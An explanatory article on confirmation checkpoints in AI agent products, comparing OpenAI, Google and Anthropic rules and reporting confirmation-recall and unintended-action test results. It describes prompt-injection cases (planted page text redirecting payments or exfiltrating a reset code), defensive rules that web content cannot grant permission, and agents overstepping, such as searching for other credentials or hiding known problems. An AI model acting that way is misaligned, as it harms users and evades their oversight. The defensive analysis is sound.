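# Confirmation checkpoints before consequential actions in AI agent products

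## What a confirmation checkpoint is and what it is meant to catch

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages and running commands. Most of these actions do little harm if they go wrong. An agent that searches for the wrong dates, for example, can search again. Payments, sent messages and deletions are harder to undo. They are consequential actions, meaning actions whose effects outside the conversation are costly, hard to undo or felt by other people.

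A confirmation checkpoint is a point where an agent stops and waits for the user's approval before taking a specific action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early browser agent, includes a typical example. A user asked Operator to email a request for a password reset. Operator wrote the email, left it open on the screen and asked whether to send it.

### The agent loop

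An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing an action and acting. A browser agent usually observes through screenshots. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the loop in five steps. The developer's software sends the model a task. It reads the actions the model returns, such as clicking a certain point or typing text, and carries them out in order. It then takes a new screenshot, sends it to the model and repeats the process until the model returns no more actions.

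The model proposes an action and ordinary software executes it, and a checkpoint goes between these steps. Developers can train or instruct the model to ask a question instead of proposing a risky click. They can also make the software hold each proposed action until a person or program approves it, which works even when the model would not have asked. For example, a sample program in the November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide runs every proposed click past an approval function, then checks again at the moment of clicking because the page may have changed. In the sample, a few lines of code give the approval, but the function could ask a person instead.

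One example will serve from here on. A user tells an agent to find a flat for the weekend, message the host, pay the $400 deposit and cancel an older booking. The agent's work might run like this:

| Step | Does it change anything outside the conversation? |
|---|---|
| 1. Search and compare listings | No |
| 2. Sign in to the rental site | Barely: it opens a session in the user's name |
| 3. Draft a message to the host | No |
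| 4. Send the message | Yes: the host reads it and may act on it |
| 5. Type the card details into the payment form | Borderline |
| 6. Pay the deposit | Yes: $400 leaves the user's account |
| 7. Find the older booking | No |
| 8. Cancel the older booking | Yes: the user loses the room and perhaps a fee |

Step 5 is borderline because OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, even before anyone presses a button. For the other steps, OpenAI advises letting the agent do as much safe work as it can and pausing immediately before the next risky action. The agent would therefore search and draft without interruption, and first stop when the message is written but not yet sent.

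A second question is useful even though the user asked for all of this at the start, because the request didn't specify which flat, what the message should say, or which of the user's bookings was the "older" one. The checkpoint shows the user the filled-in version and ties the approval to it. If the deposit rises to $460 while the confirmation is pending, the user's approval no longer covers the payment.

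### Confirmation and its neighbours

Products involve their users in several other ways, and people often call them all "keeping a human in the loop". The deposit example shows how they differ.

| Mechanism | What happens at the deposit |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent stops at the pay button and waits for a yes |
| Clarifying question | The agent asks which of two flats the user prefers |
| Pre-approval | The user has said in advance that the agent may pay $400, and it pays without asking again |
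| Plan approval | The user approves "message, pay, cancel" as a whole before the agent starts |
| Hand-off | The agent stops, and the user enters the card number and pays |
| Watch mode | The agent pays while the user looks on, and pauses if the user leaves |
| Notice after the fact | The agent pays and then reports that it has paid |
| Refusal | The agent declines to make the payment at all |

An agent asks a clarifying question to get information and a confirmation question to get permission, a difference that matters when the user does not reply. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent profile of OpenAI's 2025 product, records that the agent could seek feedback from the user and in some cases continue without it. Continuing is tolerable if the question was about the user's taste in flats, but a payment request is a checkpoint only if the agent waits for approval before paying.

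Permission also has to come from the user. A line in the host's reply saying that the guest has agreed to pay does not count. OpenAI tells developers to treat only the user's direct instructions as permission.

Hand-off protects secrets as well as money. In Operator's takeover mode, the user typed in logins and payment details while the agent took no screenshots, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. Plan approval is weak here because it comes much earlier in the task, before the search, when the plan cannot yet contain the host's name or the booking terms. Some products combine it with a later check. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then for a separate review of the finished code changes, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026).

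Watch mode resembles supervision more than approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as switching on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and staying on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or navigated away from the conversation, the agent paused. Watch mode by itself did not require the user to approve any particular action, so the user had to notice a wrong click before it took effect. It checked only that the user was present, which is a much weaker condition than the user having judged a payment. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a page for users of its Codex app, takes a looser approach, advising them to stay present for sensitive flows such as payments.

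### Between refusing and acting freely

A developer worried about the deposit could have the agent refuse to pay it. OpenAI took this approach in 2025 for the riskiest tasks. Operator would not buy or sell stocks, and ChatGPT agent would not make transfers between financial accounts. Refusing removes the risk, but the agent then cannot book the flat.

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday use, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were worse: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of wrongly removing email labels in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The sample was small, and the error rate is out of date because models have improved a great deal since. But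 a quick check by the user before the agent acts could still catch errors like these.

Coding agents face the same choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* places manual approval between a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that the agent's actions cannot reach beyond, and a setting that skips every permission request. The comparison only partly applies to the flat, because a booking has to reach the real host and the real bank, while a programmer can do much useful work inside a sandbox. Browser agents therefore depend more on manual approval.

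### Four reasons for a bad action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The reasons come from coding, but each has a counterpart in buying and messaging.

Overeager behaviour is when an agent, in trying to help, does more than the user authorised. For example, if the user's card fails when paying a deposit, the agent might use an employer's card saved in the browser. In Anthropic's incident log, a coding agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials. These actions are hard to spot because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

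An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. Suppose the user has two older bookings and the agent cancels the one for a family wedding. Anthropic describes a similar case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have been someone else's.

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or message to redirect the agent. A listing might include a line telling booking agents to send the deposit to a different account. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warns of a similar case, in which an agent looking for a restaurant for a group dinner encounters a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to an attacker's site.

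A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. If training has left an agent with the goal of completing bookings regardless of what the user wants, it might ask for approval to pay for a flat without mentioning that it knows the flat breaks the user's conditions. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this cause in practice at the time, though it tested every model for it before release.

Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. A checkpoint doesn't require a diagnosis either, since a user who sees the wrong booking can reject it without knowing why the agent chose it. However, the cause affects how far the user can trust the confirmation request. An agent that has made an honest mistake will describe its action in good faith, but a misaligned agent may not, and an injection can also distort the description. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Operator to check email,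 and the inbox held a planted message telling the agent to take a survey. Operator stopped to ask for confirmation, but it repeated the attacker's story by describing the survey as one the user had requested.

Confirmation cannot catch a user who wants the harmful thing, because that user will press yes. The OpenAI card for ChatGPT agent lists confirmations among the safeguards against mistakes and prompt injection. For harmful requests, it lists training the model to refuse, together with watch mode.

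### The agent must ask and the user must judge

A checkpoint prevents a bad action only if the agent asks before taking it and the user, once asked, recognises that it is wrong. Two quantities capture this. Confirmation recall is the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent does ask. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the user stops when asked. Roughly, they multiply:

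share of bad actions stopped = confirmation recall × catch rate

If an agent asks for confirmation before 90% of consequential actions, and the user catches half of the bad actions they are asked about, the checkpoint stops 45% of bad actions. This calculation assumes that the agent asks as reliably about bad actions as about good ones. That is doubtful under prompt injection, where the text that redirects the agent may also stop it from asking.

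The Operator system card claims that mitigations, primarily confirmations, cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI reported how often the model asked for confirmation but reported no test of how often users caught the mistakes, so the figure seems to depend on users catching nearly all of them.

### From Operator to the models of 2026

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview with confirmations, takeover mode, watch mode and refusals. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browsing with a research tool and a command line. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that the agent would request permission "before taking actions of consequence". In both products, OpenAI largely decided when the agent should stop.

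In 2026 OpenAI left more of the decision about when an agent should ask for confirmation to developers and users. GPT‑5.4, released in March, was its first general-purpose model with native computer use. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, against 72.4% for people. It also says that developers can write their own confirmation policies for the model. According to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, users can require approval before an agent sends an email or adds a calendar event. On the desktop, OpenAI's Codex asks for permission app by app and offers an "Always allow" button that pre-approves use of the whole app, though it may still ask before sensitive actions.

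ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI now sends its users to a successor called ChatGPT Work. In its current developer guide, OpenAI still calls for confirmation of purchases, data transmission and destructive changes. The guide's demonstration shows an agent waiting for approval before it submits a fictional reservation. Some coding products have begun to pass approval decisions to a second AI model.

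Wang and colleagues at UCLA provide the best available count of how common approval is. Of the 21 widely used agent systems they catalogued as of April 2026, 15 (71%) had some form of runtime approval, meaning that the agent pauses for a human decision while it works. They relied on public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and system cards. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the material and agreed on categories, then one coded the rest while the other spot-checked it.

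The count includes any system with at least one approval mechanism, even if users can switch the requests off. That mechanism can be approval of a plan, permission for a whole session or confirmation of a single action. The sample also leans towards programming. The systems with approval include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and several other coding tools, while ChatGPT and Manus are among the few that an ordinary person might use to book a flat.

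## Choosing which actions require confirmation

OpenAI publishes detailed rules on confirming actions for developers who build browser and desktop agents with its models. The rules sort risky actions into three levels. Some require a hand-off, meaning the user must perform them personally. Others require confirmation at the moment of action, whatever the user said at the start. For the rest, pre-approval can be enough. The agent may proceed if the user's original request explicitly allowed the action, and it asks if the request was unclear.

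The table gives the full lists. OpenAI does not explain each item, so the reasons in the right-hand column are inferences.

| Level | Action | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off required | The final step of changing a password | A wrong or hijacked change can lock the user out of the account |
| Hand-off required | Bypassing a browser or website safety barrier, such as an HTTPS warning or a paywall | An HTTPS warning can mean that someone is impersonating the site, and getting round a paywall may break the site's terms |
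| Always confirm | Deleting local or cloud data | The data may be gone for good |
| Always confirm | Changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access such as API keys, which let other software into an account | Outsiders may keep their access long after the task ends |
| Always confirm | Solving CAPTCHAs | These tests exist to keep automated programs out, and the site may penalise the user's account |
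| Always confirm | Installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts, browser-console code or extensions | Malicious code can take over the computer |
| Always confirm | Sending, posting, submitting or otherwise representing the user to a third party | Other people will take the words as the user's own and may act on them |
| Always confirm | Subscribing to or unsubscribing from notifications | The user may get unwanted mail or miss a notice that matters |
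| Always confirm | Confirming financial transactions | Money leaves the account, and a refund may be slow or impossible |
| Always confirm | Changing system settings such as a VPN, security settings or the computer's password | The change can weaken the protection of everything else on the computer |
| Always confirm | Taking medical-care actions | A mistake can affect the user's health |
| Pre-approval can be enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit | The task usually requires it, and the user can log out again |
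| Pre-approval can be enough | Accepting browser permission prompts | The user can usually withdraw the permission later |
| Pre-approval can be enough | Passing age verification | The user knows the answer in advance |
| Pre-approval can be enough | Accepting a website's "are you sure?" warnings | The warning often repeats a question the user has already answered |
| Pre-approval can be enough | Uploading files | The user can name the file and the destination in advance |
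| Pre-approval can be enough | Moving or renaming files | The step is easy to reverse and seldom affects anyone else |
| Pre-approval can be enough | Entering code the model has written into tools or the operating system | Running code is often the task itself |
| Pre-approval can be enough | Transmitting sensitive data, if the user explicitly approved that specific use | The user has already chosen the data and the purpose |

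The lists match those in OpenAI's June 2026 guidance, even though the company's sample code has since moved from GPT‑5.5 to GPT‑6 Astra, so OpenAI has not relaxed the thresholds as its models have improved. That makes sense if the thresholds depend mainly on the consequences of a wrong action. However, the later guidance is firmer about enforcement. It tells developers to apply the rules in their own software and treats instructions to the model only as a supplement.

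### When to ask

Under OpenAI's rule of doing the safe work first, an agent should not ask for confirmation at the start of a task if it can still make progress. An agent booking a flat for a weekend, for example, can wait until just before the risky step, when it can show the user the host's name, the exact message and the full price. Some tasks also never reach a risky step. If no flat is free that weekend, asking early about paying the deposit would waste the user's time.

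An agent can ask for one confirmation covering several risky actions if they are all imminent and well-defined. For example, it can ask the user to approve "Send this message to the host and pay the $400 deposit" if the message is written and the total is on the screen. It should not include unclear future steps, such as paying "any charges that come up later," because nobody yet knows what those charges will be.

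Sensitive data is an exception to the rule of asking late. OpenAI counts typing it into a form as transmission, so the agent has to ask before it fills in the field. A web page can run code that reads each character as it is entered, so a user who backs out at the pay button may already have given the site a card number. Visiting a web address that contains sensitive data also counts as transmission, because the address carries the data to the site. OpenAI's definition of sensitive data covers contact details, browsing history and precise location, as well as passwords, financial details and medical information.

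When the model proposes several actions at once, developers should stop the batch before the first action that needs confirmation. The model may also write a short program to operate the browser, and one run might both submit a form and cancel a booking. OpenAI advises developers to put the permission checks inside the functions the program calls, so the program halts when it reaches the risky step. If the user declines, the developer's software must report to the model which actions ran and which did not. Otherwise the agent might cancel the user's old flat even though it had not paid for the new one.

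### Whose words count as permission

A model receives the user's request and the contents of web pages in the same input, so anyone who can write on a page can give the model instructions. If text on a page could grant permission, an attacker could plant both an instruction to redirect a deposit and the approval for it, and the checkpoint would not stop the attack. OpenAI therefore tells developers that nothing the agent reads on a page or in a file can authorise an action or overrule the user.

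The rule also covers material that the user supplies. OpenAI treats text that a user pastes in or uploads, unlike text the user types, as potentially malicious. Suppose the user pastes in an email from a host asking for $400. The agent can get the amount and the due date from the email, but the user has to authorize the payment in their own words. If something on the screen looks like phishing or a prompt injection, the agent should stop, point it out and ask how to proceed.

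A user's typed instructions count as valid intent, even if the action is risky, but only in the sense that the agent need not suspect an attack. A user who types "pay the deposit" has shown that the payment is their own idea, but OpenAI's rules still require the agent to ask for confirmation at the pay button.

### The criteria behind the list

When OpenAI launched Operator, it explained in the system card that it had sorted tasks and actions by the severity of the risk, considering the potential harm to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. In its example, a user wants new shoes, and the agent searches for them, goes to the checkout and completes the purchase. That last step needs a safeguard because the wrong shoes would inconvenience and frustrate the user.

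Harm and reversibility explain much of the current list, but a designer who has to classify an action that is not on it will need to be more specific. Five questions cover most cases:

- Can the user undo the action, and how quickly?
- How much would a mistake cost in money, time or health?
- Does the action affect anyone besides the user?
- Does it speak in the user's name?
- How explicitly did the user ask for it?

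An explicit request makes it less likely that the action is wrong. The other criteria affect how much damage a wrong action would do: whether it can be reversed, what it costs, whether it affects outsiders, and whether it is taken in the user's name. A designer has to weigh both the likelihood and the damage against the burden of interrupting the user, which is calculated in a later section.

The criteria do not exactly match OpenAI's list. Uploading a file can be as irreversible as sending an email, since a recipient may download it at once. Yet a user can pre-approve only the upload. The difference may be that the user can choose a file before the task starts, while the agent usually composes the email, so the user has not seen its wording. This does not explain why OpenAI makes no exception for emails that the user dictates word for word.

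### Hard cases

A message to the host that reads "Running ten minutes late" meets three of the criteria for confirmation, because the agent cannot recall it, it reaches an outsider and it speaks for the user. A mistake would probably do almost no harm, but OpenAI's rule still requires confirmation. One argument for the rule is that an agent can judge the wording of a message to be trivial and still have the wrong recipient. Sending an email to the wrong person was one of the five more serious errors in OpenAI's test of Operator without safeguards. It would be reasonable to exempt messages when the user has supplied both the words and the recipient, because the agent then has little left to get wrong.

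An agent should ask for confirmation before a large purchase, even a refundable one. Suppose it books a $2,000 flight that the user can cancel free of charge within 24 hours. If the agent books on Friday night and the user next looks on Sunday, it is too late for a refund. Even if the user cancels in time, the refund may take days. In its Operator test, OpenAI counted errors as easy to reverse if the user could fix them within a few minutes, and many refunds would fail that standard. Designers should be more lenient with refundable purchases only when the sum is small and the user will hear about the purchase promptly.

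Unsubscribing from a newsletter is harder to classify. The stakes are low and the user can usually subscribe again, but OpenAI puts it at the same level as payments. Caution may be reasonable because the "newsletter" could turn out to be a bank's security alerts, and clicking an unsubscribe link in a spam message can confirm to the sender that the address is active. These are better reasons to check unfamiliar senders than to ask every time. If the user wants to leave 40 mailing lists, 40 separate questions would be absurd, but under the grouping rule the agent can collect the names first and ask once.

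### Whether the original request is already an approval

OpenAI includes financial transactions among the actions that require confirmation regardless of the initial request, so the agent should still confirm a purchase after the user has said "buy it". Whether this is sensible depends on which details of the purchase the user left unspecified.

A user who tells an agent "Find me a good kettle and buy it" has approved a type of action but not a particular purchase, because they have not seen the kettle, the seller or the price. A confirmation is their first chance to judge the purchase.

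When a user looking at a specific kettle priced at $40 says "buy it", there is a good case for the agent going ahead without asking for confirmation. The user has already considered the item and the price, and unnecessary questions teach people to treat confirmation as a formality. But a checkout page often contains details that the product page did not, such as a delivery charge, an old address or a box that turns a single purchase into a monthly order. The agent may also have misread which kettle the user meant.

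For sensitive data, OpenAI lets the agent skip the confirmation if the user gave "narrow, specific consent" in the initial prompt. A developer could take a middle course by applying the same test to purchases. "Buy this kettle from this shop with my saved card, for no more than $45 including delivery to my home" would pass, and the agent would ask only if the checkout page differed from those terms. This is looser than OpenAI's rule for payments, but it avoids asking the user to repeat a decision and still follows the principle that a request can approve only the details it settles. The drawback is that it relies on the agent to notice changed terms, whereas a confirmation at the pay button would let the user check too.

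### The complaint that asking defeats the purpose

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, the technology news site Futurism complained that the confirmations undercut the product. It argued that an agent should act on the user's behalf, and that having to approve important steps implied the user had to check the agent's work before trusting it with any power. Futurism objected to the need for approval itself and did not report that Operator asked too often. It also quoted a Reddit user who complained that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

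OpenAI argued in the system card released with the product that asking for confirmation gives the user a chance to intervene before a mistake takes effect. The argument is sound for purchases and emails, where a correction afterwards may come too late.

Futurism's complaint and the Reddit user's are also compatible, because an agent can ask for permission too often and for help too rarely, or the reverse. A designer who hears that an agent is annoying should find out which questions annoy people before removing any. Removing the confirmation before an email would not have helped a user whose agent was stuck on a web page.

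The complaint is a reason to keep the list short. An agent that asks only before the final payment still saves the user the searching, comparing and form-filling. If it also stops to ask about cookie banners, logins and file names, the user might find it quicker to do the task alone.

### How other companies draw the line

The comparison below includes OpenAI's and Google's guidance for developers who build their own agents. Anthropic's rules, by contrast, describe the behaviour of a finished product, Claude in Chrome, which operates a user's browser.

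| Action | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Pre-approval can be enough | Confirm | Depends on the approval mode, but entering sensitive information always needs permission |
| Sending a message | Always confirm | Confirm | Depends on the approval mode |
| Making a payment | Always confirm | Confirm | The agent may not do it |
| Permanently deleting a file | Always confirm | A safety policy applies, which developers can ask to switch off | The agent may not do it |
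| Getting past a CAPTCHA | Always confirm | The agent must not solve it and must turn to the user | The agent may not do it |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how their agents handle money. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases or financial transactions, even if the user approves them. It also bars the agent from creating accounts, handling card data and permanently deleting emails, files or messages. The ban on transactions keeps users from carelessly approving a bad payment, but they have to finish every purchase themselves. OpenAI tries to preserve some of that convenience by asking for confirmation instead.

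Anthropic is more permissive than OpenAI about messages. In the "Manually approve" mode, Claude generally asks before each action. In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer version of the side panel, Claude reviews its own actions for safety and asks only when needed, so it could send a message to the host without asking. Anthropic advises users to stay close when the work involves money or messages in their name, or to consider switching back to manual approval. A third mode, "Skip all approvals", removes the questions and the automatic review. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information, grant authorisations or change permission settings.

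Google's service includes a safety system that labels each proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. When an action needs confirmation, the developer's software must ask the user and report the answer back. Developers can ask to switch off some of the seven safety policies, but the system may still require confirmation. The policies also cover steps missing from OpenAI's lists, including cookie banners and legal terms. Google treats these as agreements that only the user should make, and its sample instructions for developers forbid the agent from accepting them on its own.

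Like OpenAI's timing rules, Google's sample instructions have the agent fill in the form or write the message first, then ask before the final click on "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". They are less clear about sensitive data. On a checkout form, one rule requires the agent to enter all the necessary information before asking, while another requires the user's permission before the agent reveals a credit card number. A developer who adapts the sample would do well to add OpenAI's rule that typing counts as transmission. The sample is also unclear about CAPTCHAs. It forbids the agent from ever solving one, yet requires the agent to ask the user to confirm before doing so. The sensible reading is that the user solves it.

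The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's main statement of how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the impact of a model's errors, along with staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world. In the flat example, the agent could then decide how to sort the listings but would need to take much more care over which booking to cancel. The principle supports OpenAI's three levels but doesn't settle which level each action belongs to.

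Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft meant to guide the company's models from 2027, has the similarly broad aim of keeping people in meaningful control of advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Asking for confirmation before the deposit would serve that aim, but the aim alone does not determine which other steps need confirmation.

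### The flat booking, step by step

Applying OpenAI's levels to the flat booking shows how much depends on the details of the original request.

| Step | Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search and compare listings | None | Goes ahead |
| 2. Sign in to the rental site | Pre-approval can be enough | Goes ahead if the user named the site and allowed the sign-in, and otherwise asks |
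| 3. Draft a message to the host | None | Goes ahead, unless the draft contains sensitive data and the agent is typing it into the site |
| 4. Send the message | Always confirm | Shows the message and recipient, then waits |
| 5. Type the card details | Pre-approval can be enough | Goes ahead if the user approved using this card for this payment, and otherwise asks before typing |
| 6. Pay the deposit | Always confirm | Waits for approval of the $400 payment |
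| 7. Find the older booking | None | Goes ahead |
| 8. Cancel the older booking | Always confirm | Names the booking and any fee, then waits |

An agent can disclose personal information while drafting a message. If it types a draft containing the user's phone number directly into a site's message box, it has transmitted the number before anyone has approved the message. The agent can avoid this by showing the draft in its conversation with the user and copying it to the site after approval.

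OpenAI's list does not mention cancelling a booking, so the designer has to apply the criteria. The user may not get the room back, there may be a fee, and the cancellation goes to another business in the user's name. These are all reasons to ask for confirmation. The user did request the cancellation, but only called the booking the "older" one, which would not be specific enough if two bookings fit that description.

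An agent that followed the original order and asked about each step separately could stop five times: to sign in, to send the message, to type the card number, to pay and to cancel. The timing rules allow fewer stops. If the user named the site and allowed the sign-in, the agent can sign in and write the message without asking. After the user approves the message, the agent can look up the older booking before it pays, since looking is safe. Typing the card number, paying the deposit and cancelling the old booking are then all imminent and well-defined, so one request can cover them, provided that the agent cancels only after the new booking has gone through.

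That leaves two confirmations. In the second, the user has to judge three things at once, so a designer may prefer to confirm the cancellation separately. With Google's sample instructions, the agent would also stop before signing in. With Anthropic's browser agent, the user would have to enter the card details and pay the deposit themselves.

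## Checking that the agent asks when it should

A list of actions that require confirmation helps only if the agent follows it. To test this, a developer can give the agent tasks that include known consequential actions, such as paying a deposit, and measure how often it asks before taking them. This rate is the agent's confirmation recall.

A test should report both recall and the share of the agent's requests that were unnecessary. If booking a flat takes 100 steps and five of them require confirmation, an agent that asks before every step has 100% recall, but 95 of its 100 requests are unnecessary. A test that reports only recall would rank this agent above one that asks before four of those five steps and no others.

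Unnecessary requests add up quickly because most steps are safe. If 5 of 100 steps are risky, and an agent asks about all 5 but also mistakenly asks about 10 safe ones, it handles 90 steps correctly, yet two thirds of its requests are unnecessary.

Both figures depend on the rules the tester uses. A request to sign in, for example, is necessary under Google's sample instructions but can be unnecessary under OpenAI's rules. The tester therefore has to choose the rules before counting anything.

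OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports recall from a test of computer use, but lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the faults that OpenAI looked for in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For that check, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in conversations typical of its predecessor's traffic, then labelled the replies automatically. A model could do well on this check and still ask for unnecessary confirmations while operating a browser.

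A better design would measure both figures on the same kind of work. OpenAI came close in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it evaluated an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. OpenAI measured how many disallowed actions the reviewer rejected and how many of 5,000 unedited requests from employees' agents the reviewer rejected. A test of whether agents ask when they should could pair risky actions with ordinary ones in the same way.

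### The results from July 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it reported a confirmation recall of 91.0%. It reported 90.8% for the older Operator running on a version of GPT-4o and 92.1% for Operator on a version of o3, so the newer product was no better at asking for confirmation.

Among the most serious actions, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100% of payments, 100% of permission changes (such as sharing a cloud document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Almost all of its failures to ask involved less critical actions.

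OpenAI added that 91.0% was an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were "false negatives", presumably cases where the agent did ask but the test didn't register it. OpenAI did not estimate the true figure. If half of the failures were false negatives, recall would be about 95.5%.

Even a high recall leaves gaps in a long task. If an agent asks about each relevant action with probability *r*, and the actions are independent, the chance that it asks about all *n* of them is *r* to the power *n*. At 91% and ten actions:

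0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

The agent would ask about all ten 39% of the time. With a recall of 95.5%, that chance rises to 63%, and the agent would need a recall of about 99.5% to have a 95% chance of asking every time.

Real failures are probably not independent. For example, an agent may always ask before making payments and never before changing notification settings. Its misses would then fall on the same kinds of task, and more than 39% of ten-action tasks would go through without a miss. But if a user's work involved changing notification settings, the agent would fail to ask every time. Testers should report recall separately for each type of action to reveal such gaps.

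Small tests can also look more reassuring than they are. OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. If these were a random sample of such tasks, an agent that fails 31% of them would still pass all eight about one time in twenty.

### Confirmation scores in 2026

OpenAI trained its earlier models on a single policy for when to ask for confirmation. It trained GPT‑5.4 to follow a written policy supplied with the task, which lets OpenAI revise the rules quickly.

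OpenAI also replaced its confirmation test with an improved version and ran it on older models for comparison. The table combines those scores with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT‑5.6.

| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
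| GPT‑5.3 Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT‑5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The general score barely changed across seven models, although the models became much better at operating computers over the same period. These scores are not directly comparable with the 91.0% from 2025 because the test changed. The remaining failures may be grading errors, as many were in the older test, or borderline cases where the policy is unclear.

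Even a small failure rate adds up over repeated payments. If GPT‑5.6 Sol's payment score of 0.98 means that it asked before 98% of payments, a user who had it make ten separate payments would face about an 18% chance of at least one going through without a request. But OpenAI did not report the number of test cases, so the gap between 0.98 and 1.00 could be chance.

These scores also missed a change that OpenAI reported in the same card. GPT‑5.6 was more likely than GPT‑5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the absolute rates were low. The general confirmation score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93 for Sol. One likely reason is that confirmation tests cover actions their designers thought of in advance, such as paying and sending, while overeager actions are often ones nobody anticipated.

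### Measuring what the agent does

Testers can also judge the agent by outcomes rather than by how many times it asks for confirmation. They check whether it destroyed data, made an unauthorised purchase or leaked something private.

OpenAI's test of data destruction places the user's own changes in the files a coding agent is working on and checks whether the agent overwrites them. GPT‑5.4 scored 0.86 for avoiding this, compared with 0.88 for GPT‑5.3 Codex. In a harder test of long jobs, GPT‑5.4 had to undo its own work without touching the user's, and it scored only 0.53 for preserving the user's work.

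GPT‑5.6 Sol later scored 0.83, slightly below GPT‑5.5's 0.88. However, earlier models had received extra instructions to be careful, while OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 to avoid overwriting files without needing those instructions. When OpenAI also required the agent to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. The combined score is useful because an agent could protect every file by doing nothing.

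The test closest to the flat booking is in the GPT‑6 Astra card, from September 2026. OpenAI placed agents in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, browsing and sales. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a written confirmation policy.

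| Unintended outcome | GPT‑5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT‑5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT‑6 Astra, no policy | GPT‑6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data leaked | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

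The written policy cut unauthorised transactions by four fifths in Sol, the older model. Astra without the policy had a slightly lower rate than Sol with it (6.8% against 7.4%), so better training achieved about as much as the rules did. Adding the policy to Astra cut its unauthorised transactions by about a third but did not reduce data leaks.

Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of cases. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens to customers. It does show that an agent can have near-perfect recall on straightforward payments and still spend money without permission when the situation is confusing. The test also doesn't measure how often Astra asked, because an agent can avoid a bad purchase either by asking or by choosing correctly on its own.

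OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a steeper fall, from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. OpenAI obtained those figures in a simpler research setup that it could also use with other companies' models. The setup left out the confirmation policy and Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second AI model checks certain actions and can block them. This probably explains why the launch post and the system card disagree. With Auto-review on, the gap was much smaller, with rates of 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra.

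In the same setup, the rates for Anthropic's models were 18.3% for Claude Fable 5, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are weak grounds for ranking the companies. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its competitor's models, and it noted that each provider's safeguards and computer tools differ. It also gave no results for the Claude models with a confirmation policy. GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded Astra in November, and its safety report is in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

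### When someone is trying to stop the agent asking

Ordinary recall tests contain no attacker, so they may overstate how reliably the agent asks under prompt injection.

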